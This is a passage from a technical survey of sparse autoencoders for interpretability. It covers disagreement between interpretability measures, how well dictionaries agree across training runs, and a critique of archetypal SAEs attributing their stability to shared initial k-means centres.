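Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with six other measures on 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three encoders and three image collections. The other measures were reconstruction accuracy, the share of active coefficients, the distance from each vector to the nearest real embedding, the highest cosine similarity between any two vectors, the share of vector pairs that are ever active together, and the monosemanticity score. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation, positive or negative, stronger than 0.6, and only one of those had the expected sign. SAEs with fewer active coefficients tended to contain near-duplicate vectors, although under the linear representation hypothesis one would expect sparse coefficients to accompany well-separated vectors.

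The measures differed even on whether an SAE helps. On CUB, the individual entries of DINOv2's final embedding scored 0.28 for autointerpretability, compared with 0.35 for a ReLU SAE. The raw entries scored slightly better for monosemanticity, at 0.060 compared with 0.050.

Some of the disagreement may come from the SAEs rather than the measures. Each SAE had 12,288 vectors, for embeddings of 384 or 768 numbers. The ReLU SAEs used about half the vectors for each patch and the TopK SAEs used about 2,400, so neither type was sparse in the usual sense. Only the third type, which picks 100 vectors one after another, was close to sparse.

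The ReLU SAEs may also have learned little. For the two vision encoders that output 768 numbers, the highest cosine similarity between any two dictionary vectors was 0.2111 on all three image collections. The expected maximum for 12,288 random vectors of 768 numbers is about 0.21, which suggests that training barely moved the dictionary vectors from their random starting points. Yet these SAEs had autointerpretability scores between 0.15 and 0.35, higher than those of most TopK SAEs. The SAEs' own encoders may have learned something useful even if their dictionaries didn't. Scoring an untrained SAE would show how much of the 0.35 requires learning.

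## Whether repeated training finds the same vectors

Some of the dictionaries that Chiaburu and colleagues tested had apparently barely moved from their random starting points, yet they received fairly good interpretability scores. Training again from a different random start is a simple way to find vectors that depend on chance. An SAE's loss has many local minima, and the initial weights and the order of the images determine which one training reaches. A vector for stripes that reappears after both have changed probably reflects something in the embeddings, while one that appears only once may be an accident of that run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well runs agree, partly because the names people work out for one run's vectors are useful for the next run only if the vectors reappear.

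### Matching two dictionaries

The vectors in a dictionary have no fixed order, so vector 12 of one run may correspond to vector 430 of another. The usual measure pairs the vectors of two dictionaries one to one, by Hungarian matching, and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs:

agreement = (1/K) Σₖ cos(dₖ, d′_π(k)), for the pairing π that makes this largest

Some papers report a distance instead, which is 1 minus the agreement.

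Suppose the first run finds vectors for stripes, water and grass at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The second run finds a = (0, 1, 0), b = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosine similarities are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Water | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The best pairing matches stripes with b, water with a, and grass with c, so the agreement is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.87. This average doesn't show that two of the vectors are identical in both runs while the third is mostly stripes. A looser measure matches each vector of the second run to its nearest neighbour in the first, even if another vector is already matched to that neighbour. Vector c is then matched to stripes and the score rises to 0.93, although the second run has no good vector for grass.

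Unrelated dictionaries score above zero because the matching picks the highest similarities available. *PhysSAE* (2026), which fits SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, therefore also reports the score for two random dictionaries of the same size. For dictionaries of 2,000 random vectors with 768 numbers each, that score would be roughly 0.1.

### How far ordinary SAEs agree

Fel and colleagues, who introduced the archetypal SAE, trained several methods repeatedly on DINOv2 embeddings of ImageNet, changing only the random seed. These are the results for dictionaries of 2,000 vectors:

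| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

As a first approximation, they take an average agreement of about 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts reappeared and the rest were new. The average alone doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if every vector had turned by 57 degrees.

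In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared individual vectors from separate training runs on language models. The vectors fell into two groups, those with a close counterpart in the other run and those without. A vector counted as shared if its reading and writing directions both matched it to the same vector in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, two runs shared 42% of their vectors on the small model Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 vectors. Even among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's vectors had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single run can miss concepts that another run finds.

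Smaller dictionaries matched more closely across training runs, as did vectors that are active more often. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the average similarity of matched vectors rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs matched less closely than SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients, as the table above shows, but Song and colleagues found the reverse and reached 0.80 with TopK. Part of this conflict may come from differences in the number of vectors that never become active, since training does little to make such vectors converge.

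### Keeping vectors inside the data

An archetypal SAE restricts each concept vector to the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. ImageNet has about 250 million DINOv2 patch embeddings, too many to average over directly, so Fel and colleagues first summarise them by 32,000 k-means centres. With the centres in the rows of C, the dictionary is

D = WC, where each row of W is non-negative and sums to 1

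Training adjusts W and leaves C fixed. If the only centres were (2, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the vector (1.5, 0.5), but no allowed weights could give (2, −1). Because the centres leave out the most extreme embeddings, this version reconstructs less accurately than an ordinary SAE. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each vector:

D = WC + Λ, where each row of Λ has length at most δ

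With this correction, the archetypal SAE explained almost as much variance as a TopK SAE and agreed far better between runs.

Fel and colleagues argue that an unrestricted vector can drift in directions unrelated to the data, while the hull prevents this. They also prove a bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries. If A and A′ are the two sets of embeddings and differ by at most ε, then

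‖D − D′‖ ≤ √K ε + 2√K min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

For two runs on the same embeddings, ε is zero and the bound is 2√K‖A‖. Any two dictionaries inside the hull satisfy that bound, however different they are, so the theorem does not explain the high agreement.

### Runs that begin in the same place

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the agreement, which is that the dictionaries are identical before training begins. In the published code, W starts as the identity matrix, so each concept vector starts at one of the k-means centres, and every run uses the same centres. The runs differ in their encoder weights and the order of their data, but the agreement score compares only the dictionaries. Two runs with the same starting dictionary and a learning rate of zero would therefore agree perfectly.

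To separate the effect of the start from that of the hull, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means centres as its starting vectors. The vision experiment used DINOv2 embeddings of images from one class, rabbits, and followed the example notebook that Fel and colleagues had released. The language experiment used one layer of Pythia-160M. The table shows the distance between two runs, so lower values mean closer agreement:

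| Method | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

When the ordinary SAE's runs all started from the same centres, they agreed with each other much more closely than the archetypal SAE's runs did. This shared start is therefore enough to explain the archetypal SAE's advantage over an ordinary SAE with a random start, and in this setting the hull constraint made agreement worse. Switching off the hull constraint and the limit on Λ gave exactly the same results as the last row, because the archetypal SAE is then an ordinary SAE that starts from the centres.

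The table has no archetypal runs with different starts, so it can't be used to tell whether the hull helps separate runs converge. Brzozowski and Chung tested this only on Pythia. They drew W and Λ at random for each run, so the dictionaries began about 0.88 apart by the nearest-neighbour measure. After training on 50 million tokens (word pieces), the archetypal runs were still about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK runs. The hull thus slowed convergence in one layer of one language model, but it is unknown whether it does so for DINOv2.

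Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and there is no wider replication yet. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to include the archetypal SAE in a comparison across two vision encoders and two language models, but left it out because they could not train it reliably enough. The criticism doesn't directly apply to the archetypal SAE's high accuracy on collages of known objects, because that test compares vectors with objects, not with vectors from another run.

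A fixed set of centres may still be useful to someone who wants a similar dictionary each time. But to show that the embeddings determine the vectors, a researcher would have to compute new centres for each run, either by starting k-means from different points or by using a different half of the images.

Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for its Gemma 2 language models. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the shared starting weights probably contributed to the close matches another group had found between SAEs from neighbouring layers.

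### Vectors that share an offset

Cosine similarity can also overstate agreement if the embeddings share a large offset from zero. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because both consist mostly of the offset (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Vectors that stay close to averages of the data inherit the data's offset from zero. Brzozowski and Chung found that different k-means centres of the same embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia. Both values fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean embedding. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the embeddings, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library.

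The offset probably accounts for only a small part of the reported difference between 0.54 and 0.93. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) of 5.89 for the archetypal dictionary. For unit vectors, the average cosine similarity within a dictionary can be at most the reciprocal of the stable rank, or 0.17 here. A common offset could therefore make unrelated vectors look somewhat alike, but not nearly identical. The shared start is the more serious problem, and it remains after centring, since Brzozowski and Chung used centred embeddings for all the distances in their table.

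### Agreement from different starts

Other methods are designed to make runs converge on the same vectors from different starting dictionaries. Choi and colleagues suspect that the SAE's encoder is partly why runs differ, because errors in its one-step estimates of the coefficients affect how training updates the vectors. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and solves for the sparse coefficients of each embedding separately. It then recalculates the sizes of the nonzero coefficients without the sparsity penalty and updates the dictionary with an extra penalty on similar vectors that are active together.

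They compared the methods on CLIP, with 12,288 vectors of which about 128 were active at a time. The random seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. The second column shows the average correlation between the coefficients of matched vectors:

| Method | Agreement of vectors | Correlation of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.271 | 0.184 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.480 | 0.437 |
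| ReLU SAE | 0.525 | 0.417 |
| TopK SAE | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| iSAE (a TopK variant designed for consistency) | 0.683 | 0.588 |
| MP-SAE (selects vectors one at a time) | 0.694 | 0.276 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 |

The TopK result is close to the 0.542 that Fel and colleagues measured on DINOv2, so agreement of about one half doesn't seem specific to one encoder. The coefficients need a separate check, because MP-SAE runs found fairly similar writing directions but often gave the same image quite different amounts of the matched concepts. ConSDL did best on both measures, but took about ten times as long to train as a TopK SAE of the same size.

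Redundant vectors can also produce a high score. When Choi and colleagues removed the penalty on similar vectors, agreement on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but about 5,600 of the 12,288 vectors were then near-duplicates of others. If both runs contain many copies of a vector for stripes, every copy has a close match in the other run, and the average rises even though no more concepts reappear.

Another approach takes less compute. It keeps the encoder but ties each reading direction to its writing direction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires wₖ·dₖ = 1 for every vector, so that adding one unit of a concept raises its own reading by one unit before any threshold applies. The reading and writing directions in the stripes and water example satisfy this condition. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, vectors from aligned SAEs matched across runs more closely than those from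 ordinary SAEs throughout training, but the paper did not test the method on vision encoders.

### Shared mixtures and divided concepts

Comparing vectors across training runs can reveal failures even when the vectors have plausible names. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. For the random copy, few vectors reappeared reliably between runs, even though automatic explanations of its vectors could still score well.

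There is also some evidence that runs agree more when they find the right vectors. On artificial embeddings with known concept vectors, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across runs and recovery of those vectors. However, each concept in these embeddings was present or absent independently of the others, so no concepts tended to occur together as sky and clouds do. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about photographs where merging is likely.

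Repeated runs can agree perfectly on a vector that mixes several concepts. In the stripes and water example, PCA returns the same two mixtures every time. An SAE that is too small to separate sky from clouds can also return the same mixture repeatedly, because all successful runs will merge them. The greater agreement of smaller dictionaries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their vectors represent single concepts. Identifiability doesn't rule out mixtures either, because the only solution that fits could be a mixture if the method's assumptions are wrong.

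Runs can disagree even when each has found real concepts. Song and colleagues created artificial data from 80 true vectors and trained SAEs that could learn 160. The learned dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true vectors but only 0.77 to one another. Because the SAEs had more vectors than they needed, they could represent the same concept in several ways, and the spare vectors differed between runs.

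Different runs may also divide real concepts differently. One run might learn separate vectors for songbirds and ducks, while another separates flying birds from perched ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this kind of ambiguity when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of a run's vectors reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Much longer training reduced the second group only to about 8%. The vectors in this group differed between runs, but the subspace they spanned was similar in every run.

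They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but each vector they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The same could happen with hue in a vision encoder. If two runs found the four hue vectors of the earlier example, but one set was rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other, even the best-matched vectors would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although both sets span the same plane. Comparing the planes instead of single vectors would reveal this agreement, but it would not show which four hues, if any, should have their own vectors.
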